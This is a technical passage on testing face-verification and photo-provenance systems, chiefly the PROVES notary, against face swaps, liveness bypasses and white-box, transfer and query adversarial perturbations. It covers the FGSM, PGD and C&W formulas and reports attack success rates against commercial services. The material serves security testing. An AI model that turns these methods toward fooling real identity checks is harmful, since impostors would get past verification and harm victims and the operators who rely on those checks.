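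Fernando and colleagues also describe a detector that compares the face and voice in a video with those in at least ten genuine videos of the same person. This could protect a well-known politician, but it is less useful for a bank that has only a new customer's document photograph.

A capture check looks for evidence that a live person is in front of the camera. It may stop an attacker who holds up a swap on a screen, but it is weaker if the attacker can replace the camera's video with a swapped one. The swap keeps the real blinks and head turns of the person in the target video. Fernando and colleagues consider physical face-recognition systems difficult to fool with deepfakes but say online ones can be fooled, because current software can imitate blinking and small muscle movements. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which FaceShifter and SimSwap were good at getting past commercial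 liveness checks.

Blinking or turning on request is therefore weak evidence on its own. The operator also needs evidence that the video came directly from the camera. Testers should show swapped faces to the camera and, on a test copy of the system, replace the camera's video with face-swapped video.

### Protecting photographs from swapping

People can also alter their own photographs before posting them, so that swap software extracts the wrong identity. Early methods tried to make the swap look wrong, but did little to stop verifiers from matching it. Wang and colleagues found that Tencent still accepted more than 70% of such swaps, and Face++ more than 80%.

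Their own method changes the embedding instead. It looks for a protected photograph x′ that moves as far as possible from the original x in embedding space, while no pixel value changes by more than the budget ε:

maximise D(E(x′), E(x)), with |x′ − x| ≤ ε for every pixel value.

E is a face network, and D combines one minus the cosine similarity of the embeddings with their average squared difference. The method also compares the network's later internal layers and applies random blurring, resizing and cropping during the search. The search uses a surrogate model because the person posting the photograph usually doesn't know which encoder the swapper will use.

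With changes of up to nine brightness levels out of 255, this protection reduced the three commercial services' acceptance rates for swaps from 91.6–99.9% to 0–16.7%. It worked best with ArcFace as the surrogate, probably because the swap models used similar encoders. Wang and colleagues describe the changes as invisible below seven levels but say that some become noticeable at nine.

Luo and colleagues instead use a generator to redraw the photograph from a changed embedding, which lowered the average score of the resulting swaps from 84.03 to 53.87 on Baidu and from 76.48 to 35.61 on Tencent. Lyu and colleagues combine a perturbation of about five brightness levels with a change in the face's lighting. On Amazon's service, average scores for the five swap models fell to between 7.1 and 14.9. When 72 people rated the pictures, they reported strong visible flaws in 34.5% of ratings for the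 protected photographs, compared with 7.4% for the originals.

Ordinary edits can undo the protection. Yao and colleagues applied 30 of them, including blur, compression and cropping, to protected photographs and then gave the results to SimSwap. They assumed that the person protecting the photograph had full access to the swap model, which most people would not have. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the swap and the source, so a lower number means better protection.

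| Edit before swapping | No protection | Standard perturbation | Perturbation prepared for edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 0.192 | 0.181 |
| Blur | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.234 |
| Compression | 0.498 | 0.366 | 0.236 |
| Added noise | 0.495 | 0.355 | 0.258 |
| Cropping, flipping and other geometric changes | 0.438 | 0.363 | 0.255 |

The standard perturbation lowered the similarity by 0.342 without an edit but by only 0.008 after blurring, a loss of about 98% of the protection. To prepare a perturbation for edits, Yao and colleagues applied random edits to the photograph while computing the perturbation. A second network learned which edits to apply most often. It mostly selected blur and noise and rarely selected hue changes, because preparing for a hue change gave little protection against other edits.

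Other researchers report much less damage from edits, but their tests were different. Wang and colleagues found that acceptance stayed low after blurring and compression, but they had included blur when computing the protection. Lyu and colleagues found little effect from compression, resizing and rotation, but they did not test blur, the most damaging edit for the standard perturbation. Luo and colleagues did test blur, but they measured whether face networks recognised the edited photograph, not whether a swap made from it would pass.

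These perturbations can't replace hardening the verifier, because one unprotected photograph of the victim is enough for an attacker. For the same reason, test swaps should be made from unprotected photographs.

Protection might also cause genuine customers to fail their own identity checks if they supply a protected photograph as a reference. In tests by Luo and colleagues, four face networks found the right person for an average of 88% of unprotected photographs, but only 30% of protected ones.

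A publisher who protects a picture after PROVES has signed it risks a false alarm, because the faces would no longer match the signed record. Protecting the picture before signing avoids this, but blurring the copy later could move a face's embedding back towards the person's real one and away from the record.

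## Testing with perturbations when the model is known

Adversarial perturbations, unlike face swaps, leave the person in the picture unchanged. A tester who has the network can find dangerous perturbations without guessing, because the network's gradients show which way to change each pixel value.

### Why faint noise can move an embedding

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the cosine similarity c between a selfie and somebody else's document photograph. Each pixel value i has a gradient gᵢ, the rate at which c rises when that value rises. If the attacker changes each value by a small amount uᵢ, the similarity changes by approximately

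g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + … + gₙuₙ.

With a budget of ε, each uᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε. The sum is largest when the attacker raises every value that has a positive gradient by the full ε and lowers every value that has a negative gradient by the full ε. Every term is then positive, so

largest change in c ≈ ε (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε at 4/255, the largest change in the cosine is about 590 times the mean absolute gradient. A mean of about 0.00085 is therefore enough to shift the cosine by 0.5. At that rate, changing one value across its whole range would move the cosine by less than 0.001, but the attack works because it changes tens of thousands of values at once and their effects add up in the same direction.

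Random noise of the same strength has a much smaller effect. If every gradient had a size of 0.00085 and the noise raised or lowered each value by four levels at random, most of the effects would cancel out. The typical shift would be 0.5 divided by the square root of 37,632, or about 0.003. A verifier can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still be easy to attack.

The estimate is a linear approximation. It treats the gradients as constant, although they change with the picture, and it can give a cosine above 1. The tester has to run an attack to measure how far a particular network's score moves.

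### Computing the perturbation

Let x be the original picture, x′ the altered one and r the reference photograph. The squared distance between the embeddings of x′ and r is d(x′, r). The two goals are

dodging: maximise d(x′, r)

impersonation: minimise d(x′, r)

with |x′ − x| ≤ ε for every pixel value. Dodging succeeds when d reaches the threshold δ, and impersonation succeeds when d falls below it. Because d = 2 − 2c, the attacker could equally well lower or raise the cosine.

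The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues presented in 2015, takes a single step. For dodging, the altered picture is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇d),

where ∇d is the list of gradients of d, one for each pixel value, and "sign" replaces each gradient with +1, −1 or 0. For impersonation, the plus in front of ε becomes a minus. If a pixel value is 100 and its gradient is positive, a dodging attack with a budget of four levels changes it to 104, however small the gradient is.

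Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradients after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇d(xₜ, r))).

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. In the example, the pixel value must stay between 96 and 104, so if a step takes it to 104.5, the projection returns it to 104. The projection also keeps every value within the range that an image can store. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget. The basic iterative method (BIM) starts from the original picture but is otherwise the same. Yang and colleagues used BIM for RobFR because it and PGD gave similar results.

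Extra steps help a lot in practice because the linear approximation is not exact; if it were, FGSM would already be the best possible attack. On a ResNet50 network, Yang and colleagues found that the median change needed for dodging was 2.64 brightness levels with FGSM and 1.59 with BIM.

Some attacks look for the smallest successful change instead of fixing a budget. Yang and colleagues adapted one of these, the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), to face verification. For dodging, it minimises

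|x′ − x|² + k · max(δ − d(x′, r), 0).

The first term penalises changes to the picture. The second penalises a distance below the threshold and becomes zero once the attack succeeds. The constant k sets the balance between them.

### Why testers assume full access

Most attackers don't have the network they want to fool. Kilany and Mahfouz point out that developers may have trained the real model to resist white-box attacks. That training is a reason to run a white-box attack on the hardened model, since otherwise nobody knows how well the training worked.

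An attacker who has the network can do everything that an attacker without it can, and can also use its exact gradients, so a strong white-box test covers both. Testing only with attacks computed on other networks can make a network look much safer than it is. Shapira and colleagues found that SwinT, a transformer network, recognised 49% of same-person pairs from LFW when they computed a semantic attack directly on it, but 90–97% when they computed the attack on convolutional networks.

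A white-box result also stays valid if somebody steals the network or the attacker finds a better surrogate. PROVES depends on keeping its network secret, so a white-box result shows what would happen if the network were leaked.

An attack searches for a harmful perturbation but can miss one that exists, so the measured success rate is a lower limit on the true worst-case rate.

### The RobFR benchmark

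RobFR dates from 2020, and its networks are now old, but it is still useful for its design and for the number of networks that it compares under the same conditions. Yang and colleagues used the standard LFW test of 3,000 same-person pairs for dodging and 3,000 different-person pairs for impersonation. They detected and aligned the faces before attacking them, and gave each network the threshold that worked best for it on LFW. (The benchmark also covers black-box attacks and nine defended models.)

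They measured the attack success rate, the share of pairs the verifier gets wrong after the attack, at a range of budgets. They also measured the smallest change that fooled the network on each pair. To find it, they increased the budget until the attack worked, then halved the interval between the last failure and the first success ten times.

The table shows the median smallest change, in brightness levels, under BIM with 20 steps. The loss function is the penalty that training minimises. In face networks, it controls how the embeddings of different people spread apart.

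| Network | Architecture | Loss function | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | InceptionResNet | Triplet | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| SphereFace | Sphere20 | A-Softmax | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| CosFace | Sphere20 | CosFace | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| ArcFace | IR-SE50 | ArcFace | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| MobileFace | MobileFaceNet | CosFace | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| MobileNet | MobileNet | CosFace | 1.22 | 0.83 |
| MobileNetV2 | MobileNetV2 | CosFace | 1.17 | 0.91 |
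| ShuffleNetV1 | ShuffleNetV1 | CosFace | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | CosFace | 1.23 | 0.84 |
| ResNet50 | ResNet50 | CosFace | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Softmax-IR | IResNet50 | Softmax | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| SphereFace-IR | IResNet50 | A-Softmax | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| AM-IR | IResNet50 | AM-Softmax | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| CosFace-IR | IResNet50 | CosFace | 1.78 | 1.09 |
| ArcFace-IR | IResNet50 | ArcFace | 1.72 | 1.25 |

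These results fit the earlier estimate. On ArcFace, half the impostors needed no more than 1.20 levels to close the gap of about 0.284 between a typical stranger's score and the threshold. That implies a mean absolute gradient of roughly 0.0016 along the way, about twice the 0.00085 in the example.

Yang and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more for robustness than the loss function, and that larger networks resist attacks better. Their figures support this for dodging. Among the eight networks trained with the CosFace loss, the median ranges from 1.17 to 1.78 levels depending on the architecture. Among the five that share the IResNet50 architecture, it ranges from 1.41 to 1.78 depending on the loss. For impersonation, the median varies more with the loss (0.92 to 1.41) than with the architecture (0.77 to 1.09).

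Even the dodging comparison is unreliable. AM-IR and CosFace-IR, the two ends of the loss range, use the same architecture, and Yang and colleagues note that AM-Softmax and the CosFace loss have the same formula. The gap between the two networks must therefore come from something else, such as the settings or chance in training. The benchmark has only one network for each combination, so it can't separate such effects from those of the loss function.

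No architecture made a network safe. Every median in the table is below two levels, and Xie and colleagues allow four.

### Newer white-box results

Recent tests show much the same weakness. The attack in *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) is designed mainly for networks that the attacker doesn't have, but it also fooled the networks it was computed on 100% of the time. Semantic edits work too. At the largest budget of the attack on SwinT, ArcFace recognised 31.5% of same-person LFW pairs and MagFace, a newer design, recognised 28.7%, although people also found these heavily edited faces harder to match.

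*Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack* (Mahmoudifar, 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown for pixel perturbations. It tests an older network, InceptionResnetV1, which turns a 160-by-160-pixel crop into 512 numbers. Mahmoudifar set the threshold on one group of people and tested on another, then attacked 200 same-person and 200 different-person pairs that the verifier had judged correctly. The table gives the share of each type of pair for which the attacks reversed the verifier's decision, with the perturbation budgets converted to brightness levels.

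| Budget (levels) | Dodging, FGSM | Dodging, PGD | Impersonation, FGSM | Impersonation, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 6.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.51 | 14.5% | 16.5% | 29% | 32.5% |
| 0.77 | 22.5% | 27.5% | 43.5% | 55.5% |
| 1.02 | 31.5% | 39% | 62.5% | 72% |
| 1.28 | 39.5% | 49.5% | 72% | 82.5% |

The threshold, a cosine of 0.227, again helps explain why impersonation was easier. It was closer to the test's average for different-person pairs (−0.009) than to its average for same-person pairs (0.607). An impostor therefore had to raise the score by about 0.24 on average, while someone dodging had to lower it by about 0.38.

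RobFR's FaceNet has the same type of architecture but a stricter threshold, equivalent to a cosine of 0.42. On this model, impersonation needed a larger change than dodging. The two networks were trained differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that testers should report the threshold with every attack result.

Mahmoudifar's threshold was also very lenient, letting in 8.3% of strangers before any attack.

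### Signs of a faulty test

A low success rate may mean that the network is strong or that the attack is weak. The easiest check is to double the number of steps. If the success rate rises noticeably, the first run stopped too early.

The step size also matters. Yang and colleagues set α to 1.5ε divided by the number of steps, so a pixel value could move one and a half times the budget in total. This lets the attack correct an early step in the wrong direction. Mahmoudifar took seven steps of ε/7, so a value could reach the edge of the budget only if all seven went in the same direction. A longer attack would probably have reversed more decisions than the table shows.

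The tester should also raise the budget until every attack succeeds. With no limit, an impostor could replace the selfie with the victim's photograph, so if the success rate levels off below 100%, the attack isn't working properly. The tester should also suspect a fault if FGSM does better than PGD, or if a perturbation computed on a surrogate does better than one computed on the network itself.

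Another common fault is a blocked gradient. Suppose a system rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before passing the picture to the network. A tiny change in a pixel value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the computed gradient is zero, the attack returns the picture unchanged, and the system appears perfectly robust. An attacker can get round this by computing the gradients without the rounding, then checking the result with the rounding restored.

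Gradients can also vanish by accident. If a dodging test compares the altered picture with its original, the distance starts at its minimum of 0, where every gradient is zero. FGSM then leaves the picture unchanged, while PGD's random start avoids the problem.

Comparing attacks can reveal such faults. For dodging on RobFR's 15 ordinary networks, C&W needed at most about 9% less change than BIM, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value. On a system that first recompressed the picture as a JPEG, C&W needed 45% less, 0.75 levels compared with 1.36 for BIM. A tester who had run only BIM would have greatly overestimated the system's protection.

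Mahmoudifar also tried JPEG recompression, which reduced PGD's overall success at the largest budget from 66% to about 40%. But the attack computed its perturbations without the recompression step, so the result applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Mahmoudifar warns that an attacker who knows about it may be able to bypass it.

An attack that works properly can also give misleading results if the threshold is wrong. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined 13 methods for protecting photographs from face recognition. Ten used the same four thresholds, one per network, which researchers had been copying since 2021. These thresholds are supposed to accept 1% of strangers. They accepted 0.8–2.0% on aligned faces, but 2.3–5.4% on whole photographs, which many of the methods used. Pictures of different people score higher when they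 share similar backgrounds and framing.

A low threshold makes impersonation easier and dodging harder. When Parlayıcı and colleagues corrected a threshold that was too low, the success rate of the impersonation method AMT-GAN fell from 30.2% to 14.1% with no change to the attack. A tester should therefore set the threshold separately for each network, using the same detection and alignment as the real system, and set it again after any retraining.

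A test can also use the wrong input. Parlayıcı and colleagues computed perturbations on whole photographs and tested them on networks that the attack had not used. Dodging succeeded 54.8% of the time when they shrank the whole photograph to fit the network, but 24.4% when they detected, aligned and cropped the face first. Much of the noise depended on exactly which points of the photograph the resizing sampled. Including the alignment step in the attack's gradient calculation raised the success rate to 74.6%, so alignment is not a defence.

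Mahmoudifar and the RobFR team avoided this mismatch by attacking faces that were already aligned. Their results describe the network but don't show whether a perturbed photograph would still work as an attack after detection and alignment. A test of the whole system should alter the full photograph, save it as an ordinary image file and run it through every step. Saving matters because rounding pixel values to the nearest whole level would erase any change smaller than half a level.

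RobFR's attacks also use the same reference photograph that the verifier later compares with the altered picture, which suits a worst-case test. As with swaps, the tester can measure the more realistic case separately by computing the perturbation against one photograph of the victim and comparing the altered picture with another.

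## Testing with black-box attacks

Published results differ widely on how well attacks work against a network the attacker doesn't have. Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, got almost 90% of impostors past networks they hadn't used to compute the attack. Xie and colleagues found that black-box attacks on PROVES almost always failed.

### Why perturbations transfer

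The usual explanation is that networks trained for the same task on similar photographs learn to rely on similar features. A change that makes the eyes look more like the victim's to one network will probably have the same effect on another.

The linear estimate for white-box attacks can show how similar the two networks have to be. Let gᵢ be the gradients of the cosine similarity on the surrogate and hᵢ those on the real network. The attacker changes each pixel value by ε in the direction given by the sign of gᵢ, so the real network's cosine changes by approximately

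ε (h₁ sign(g₁) + h₂ sign(g₂) + … + hₙ sign(gₙ)).

A pixel value helps the attacker if its two gradients have the same sign and hurts if they have opposite signs. If all the hᵢ are equally large and the signs agree for a share p of the values, the attack keeps

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

of its white-box effect. In the earlier example, a white-box attack with a budget of four levels shifted the cosine by 0.5.

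| Share of signs that agree | Effect kept | Shift in the cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | about 0 |
| 51% | 2% | 0.01 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.1 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.3 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.5 |

With 80% agreement, a stranger whose similarity score starts at 0 would pass ArcFace's threshold of 0.284. Even 51% agreement has several times the effect of random noise.

A perturbation can also fit the surrogate too closely. Zhong and Deng tracked the embedding distance between impostor and victim for 100 pairs during several attacks. Compared with the plain attack, attacks that kept varying the picture or the network ended with a larger distance on the surrogate but a smaller distance on three other networks. A tester therefore can't pick the best black-box attack by its success on the surrogate.

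### Making a perturbation transfer better

One way to improve transfer is to target the victim's embedding instead of an identity label. During training, a face network often has a final layer that classifies photographs as one of the people in the training set. A label-level attack pushes the picture towards one of those people. The victim normally isn't among them, so the attacker has to target the training identity that is most similar to the victim according to the surrogate. A feature-level attack directly reduces the distance to the victim's embedding, as the white-box attacks above do. Zhong and Deng suggest that this transfers better because the embedding spaces of different networks have more in common.

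Momentum changes how the attack uses its gradients. The attack keeps a running total m of the gradients from all its steps,

mₜ₊₁ = μ·mₜ + ∇d / |∇d|₁,

and takes each step according to the sign of m. Here |∇d|₁ is the sum of the gradients' absolute values, which gives every step the same weight, and μ sets how much of the old total to keep. A direction that helps at only one step tends to cancel out, while a direction that keeps helping builds up.

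Another method is to randomly shift, rotate or rescale the picture before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation has to work on many versions of it. Yang and colleagues adapted this idea to faces after noticing that different face networks rely on different regions of the same face. A perturbation that mostly alters the region the surrogate relies on may miss the one that matters to the target. Their landmark-guided cutout blanks out four small squares at each step, centred on randomly chosen landmarks such as an eye or the nose, so the attack has to use the rest of the face as well. It transferred better than momentum alone, and better than blanking out random parts of the picture.

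The attacker can also vary the surrogate. An ensemble attack averages the gradients of several networks, so the quirks of any one network have less influence. DFANet, Zhong and Deng's method, gets a similar effect from a single network by switching off a random share of its internal outputs at each step, which creates a new variant of the network each time. The share must be large enough that the variants differ, but not so large that they can no longer recognise faces, which would make their gradients useless.

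Zhong and Deng measured these gains on four networks with the same architecture, each trained on a different collection of photographs. They attacked each network with perturbations computed on each of the other three, which gives 12 combinations. The test used 10,000 impostor–victim pairs, a budget of ten brightness levels and thresholds that accept 1 in 1,000 strangers.

| Attack | Average success | Lowest | Highest |
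|---|---|---|---|
| Label-level, repeated steps | 11% | 1% | 32% |
| Feature-level, repeated steps | 28% | 5% | 66% |
| … with momentum | 39% | 15% | 67% |
| … with momentum and varied inputs | 79% | 50% | 92% |
| … with momentum, varied inputs and DFANet | 88% | 64% | 97% |

Varying the inputs improved the attacks most. Part of this gain may come from extra computation, because attacks with varied inputs improved as the number of steps rose from 13 to 1,500. Extra steps barely improved the plain attack or the attack that used only momentum.

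The choice of surrogate also makes a large difference. The plain feature-level attack succeeded 5–11% of the time when Zhong and Deng computed it on the network trained on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of about 490,000 photographs. It succeeded 32–66% of the time when they used the one trained on VGGFace2, which has 3.31 million. As with swap models, the tester should therefore report the results for each surrogate separately.

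### Attacks that redraw the face

Generative attacks use an image generator to alter the face instead of adding noise. *Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) is a recent diffusion-based example. For each impostor and victim, it trains a small set of weights added to an existing generator, leaving the original weights unchanged. The training rewards similarity to the victim on several face networks, penalises similarity to the impostor and confines the edits to the face. These edits change broader structures than pixel noise does, which may help them transfer, since broad structures are more likely to affect every face network.

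The attack succeeded 85.9% of the time in black-box tests, averaged over four face networks. That was about 16 percentage points more than a noise-based attack and 3 points more than an attack that adds make-up.

The attack has no fixed pixel budget, so this rate isn't comparable with those in the table above. Ahmadieh and Karimian report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image difference, of 28.18 decibels. This corresponds to a root-mean-square change of

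255 / 10^(28.18/20) ≈ 10 levels

per pixel value across the picture. The changes within the face must be larger, because the attack leaves most of the background alone. The success rate also depends on the thresholds.

A tester should also check whether the attack has made the impostor look like the victim to people. If so, the result is closer to a face swap than to a perturbation, and training the network to keep recognising the impostor has the same problem as it does with swaps.

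### What the attacker knows about the target

An attacker who knows the target's architecture or training data can build a closer surrogate. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues measured how much each kind of knowledge helps. They trained five networks to identify which of 100 people a photograph shows, then ran a PGD dodging attack with a budget of eight levels on one photograph of each person. If the attacker didn't know the architecture, the surrogate was an ensemble of the other four architectures.

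| Target | Knows neither | Knows the training photographs | Knows the architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 40% | 51% | 93% | 94% |
| FaceNet | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 87% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 87% | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 81% | 78% | 86% | 96% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the target model's architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing its training data. Their clearest case is an attack that digitally adds patterned stickers to the cheeks and forehead. Against FaceNet, it succeeded 1% of the time when the attacker knew only the training photographs and 92% when the attacker knew only the architecture. The 50-layer ArcFace was an exception in the PGD test, where an ensemble of surrogates with the wrong architectures did better than a single surrogate with the right one.

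The experiment's design probably exaggerates the difference. An attacker without the training photographs had other photographs of the same 100 people, and so lost little. Tong and colleagues also built every network by adding a layer to a public, pretrained network and training it further, so a surrogate with the right architecture probably started from the same weights as the target. If so, the result shows how useful it is to know which public network an operator adapted, and is weaker evidence about architecture in general.

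In Zhong and Deng's tests, an attack's success depended on how closely the surrogate matched the target in both architecture and training photographs. With the same training photographs, a plain attack computed on a ResNet-50 succeeded 40% of the time against SENet-50, a related design, and 12% against the less similar Inception-ResNet. With the same architecture but different photographs, the rate ranged from 5% to 66%. Yang and colleagues likewise found that perturbations transferred well within a family of architectures and between networks trained with similar loss functions. Perturbations computed on FaceNet, which has an unusual architecture and loss, transferred worst. An operator can make a surrogate less useful by choosing an uncommon design, but only until attackers obtain a similar network.

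The 100-person task also differs from face verification, where the person usually wasn't in the training data. For verification, Tong and colleagues used a threshold that accepts 1 in 1,000 strangers. Attackers who used PGD without knowing the architecture or the training data succeeded 26% of the time against VGGFace and 55% against FaceNet. Tong and colleagues describe verification as more vulnerable than the 100-person task. Their results for stickers, patterned glasses and face masks fit that description, but PGD succeeded less often in verification.

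### Different face detectors

An attack built on an exact copy of the network may still fail if the real system crops the face differently. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect by using the same ArcFace network for the attack and the verifier but changing the face detector or the method of shrinking the picture. They tested seven detectors, four shrinking methods and three dodging attacks with budgets of 8 or 12 levels on 3,000 high-resolution photographs of 300 people.

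The attacks almost always succeeded when the attack and the verifier used the same detector, but the success rate fell by up to 78 percentage points when the detectors differed. The success rate of LowKey, an attack designed to protect photographs from face recognition, fell from 100% to 22% in one pairing of the detectors MediaPipe and OpenCV, but only to 95% when the two were swapped. It was 99% in a pairing of MTCNN and RetinaFace. The shrinking method made little difference.

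Each detector draws a somewhat different box around the face, so the same noise reaches the network at a different scale and position. To account for this, Croft and colleagues computed each step of the attack on nine versions of the picture, five cropped by different detectors and four resized in different ways. This improved transfer by up to 27%. If a tester uses only one detector for the attack, the attack may therefore be weakened by a mismatch that a real attacker could reduce.

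### Attacks on commercial services

Commercial services are a harder test because the researchers know neither the network nor the detector. For RobFR, Yang and colleagues used landmark-guided cutout to compute perturbations on four public networks, then submitted the perturbed images to Microsoft's service. With perturbations limited to eight levels, dodging succeeded 76.7% of the time and impersonation 65.0%. Tencent's service resisted better, but they still considered it too unreliable for security-critical use.

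Zhong and Deng made a public test set, TALFW, by altering 4,069 photographs from the LFW benchmark with their transfer attacks. They perturbed the aligned faces, put them back into the original photographs and submitted each pair to the services only once. LFW has equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Verifier | Accuracy on LFW | Accuracy on TALFW |
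|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, 100 layers | 99.8% | 63.5% |
| Amazon | 99.5% | 69.3% |
| Microsoft | 98.1% | 70.9% |
| Baidu | 97.7% | 72.1% |
| Face++ | 97.0% | 73.9% |
| All four services combined | 99.7% | 72.3% |

The four services combined were more accurate on ordinary photographs than any one of them alone, but they gave little protection against the attack. The services evidently tended to fail on the same pairs. An operator who adds a second verifier as a safeguard should therefore test both on the same perturbed pictures, since multiplying their separate error rates could greatly underestimate how often both fail.

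These results date from 2020, and the companies have probably changed their networks since. TALFW is still useful as a quick first test because testers can run it without computing any attacks. But it is a fixed set that developers may have trained on, so a good score doesn't prove that a system is robust.

A stricter threshold gives only limited protection against transferred perturbations. In a separate test on Face++, Zhong and Deng used an ensemble of three networks and DFANet, with a budget of ten levels. Impersonation succeeded 88.4% of the time at the threshold that Face++ recommends for accepting 1 in 1,000 strangers, 81.7% at 1 in 10,000 and 73.7% at 1 in 100,000. Tightening the threshold from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 stopped only about a sixth of the successful attacks.

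### Attacks that query the system

A query attack needs no surrogate. If the system returns a similarity score, the attacker can change the picture slightly and see whether the score rises. Estimating a single gradient by changing one pixel value at a time would take 37,632 queries for a 112 by 112 colour crop. Practical methods need far fewer because they change many values together. If the system answers only yes or no, the attacker learns less from each query and has to search along the boundary between accepted and rejected pictures.

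A limit on attempts makes such searches very slow. At five attempts a day, the 50,000 queries that *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* allows for impersonation would take 27 years. Zhong and Deng write that a system can detect large numbers of queries relatively easily. Tong and colleagues consider query attacks less practical than attacks computed entirely offline.

A limit on queries has to cover every route to the network, because an attacker may be able to spread queries over many accounts. If the operator bought its verifier from a company that also sells it to others, the attacker may be able to query the same network through a separate account. Returning only yes or no, without a score, gives the attacker less information from each query.

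A limit also does less against transfer. Suppose a transferred picture has a 5% chance of passing and the system allows five attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

The attempts are unlikely to be independent, because an impostor who fails once against a particular victim is more likely to fail again. A tester can measure the real figure by preparing five different pictures for each pair of impostor and victim and counting the pairs for which at least one picture passes.

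Request limits are harder to set for image verification because the PROVES notary has to answer every viewer's browser, and a popular photograph may produce millions of legitimate requests. Those requests mostly concern a few versions of the picture, whereas a query attack sends thousands of slightly different ones. The notary could therefore limit the number of different copies submitted for each signed record instead of the total number of requests. Xie and colleagues didn't test such query attacks.

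### The black-box test of PROVES

Xie and colleagues tested an attack in which a forger perturbs a replaced face until it matches the record of the original one. They split the CelebFaces training photographs in half and trained one network on each half, using one as the notary's network and the other as the forger's surrogate. They computed perturbations on the surrogate with PGD, using budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, then scored the perturbed faces on the notary's network.

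The paper misstates the attack's objective. It says that the forger wants the impostor's face to pass as the original but *minimises* the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. Minimising it would make the faces match less well, so the forger has to maximise it. The error is probably only in the text, because the same passage reports that white-box attacks fooled the network, and they would not have done so by pushing the scores down.

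Xie and colleagues plotted the scores of the attacked faces next to those of genuine faces after harmless edits. The two groups were clearly separated, and the threshold of 0.7 caught nearly all the forgeries while accepting the vast majority of genuine faces. They got similar results with the Inception-ResNet and the Squeeze-and-Excitation network.

They then tried several stronger versions of the attack:

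- **Shifted boxes.** The forger computed a perturbation for the original face box and for boxes moved by 10% up, down, left and right, then used whichever worked best. This covers a forger who can make the detector draw its box slightly off-centre. The attack became slightly stronger, but the separation remained clear.
- **Ensemble and momentum.** Neither was significantly more effective than the basic attack.
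- **Predicted labels.** The forger trained the surrogate on predicted identity labels instead of the original ones, which can make a surrogate imitate its target more closely. This didn't help significantly either.

A real forger could use the embeddings that PROVES publishes to mount a stronger attack than the last variant, so a tester should also try a surrogate trained on those embeddings.

The results are also hard to check, because Xie and colleagues present them as curves without success rates and don't give the number of PGD steps. Their step size was 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is 2.55 brightness levels, which exceeds the smaller budget of two levels and leaves little room for fine adjustment. Smaller steps might have produced a stronger attack, but the coarse step can't fully explain the weak transfer, since white-box PGD succeeded.

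### Why PROVES found so little transfer

The surrogate is unlikely to explain the weak transfer. It had the same architecture as the notary's network and was trained on the other half of the same collection, which should have helped the forger. The test differed in other ways from those with strong transfer.

| | PROVES | Yang and colleagues | Zhong and Deng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine threshold | 0.7 | about 0.42 for FaceNet, 0.28 for ArcFace | set to accept 1 in 1,000 strangers |
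| Budget in brightness levels | 2 or 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Strongest attack | shifted boxes, ensemble or momentum | momentum with landmark-guided cutout | momentum, varied inputs and DFANet together |

Yang and colleagues give their thresholds as squared distances, 1.159 for FaceNet and 1.432 for ArcFace. The table converts these to cosines. If an unaltered impostor scores about 0, a forger has to raise the score by 0.7 to fool PROVES, roughly two and a half times the increase needed to fool ArcFace.

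PROVES can use this threshold because it compares a picture with its own original. In Mahmoudifar's test, which compared different photographs, a threshold of 0.7 would have rejected even the average same-person pair.

For a rough idea of how budget and threshold combine, suppose a transferred perturbation raises an impostor's score by 0.06 for each brightness level.

| Budget | Impostor's score | ArcFace (0.284) | FaceNet (0.42) | PROVES (0.7) |
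|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 0.24 | reject | reject | reject |
| 8 levels | 0.48 | accept | accept | reject |
| 10 levels | 0.60 | accept | accept | reject |

The same attack looks strong with a budget of eight levels and a threshold of 0.42, but useless if the budget drops to four levels or the threshold rises to 0.7.

The methods also differed in strength. In Zhong and Deng's tests, momentum raised the average success rate from 28% to 39%, while adding varied inputs raised it to 79%. Xie and colleagues tried momentum but no random shifts, rotations or rescaling during the attack. Their shifted boxes differ from such random shifts because the forger computed a separate perturbation for each box, not one that worked for all of them.

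This explanation is an inference that nobody seems to have tested directly. Cosine similarities from different networks aren't strictly comparable. Xie and colleagues' networks may give photos of two different people higher scores in general, which would make the 0.7 threshold less strict than it looks. A fairer comparison would use the share of unaltered photo pairs of different people that each threshold accepts.

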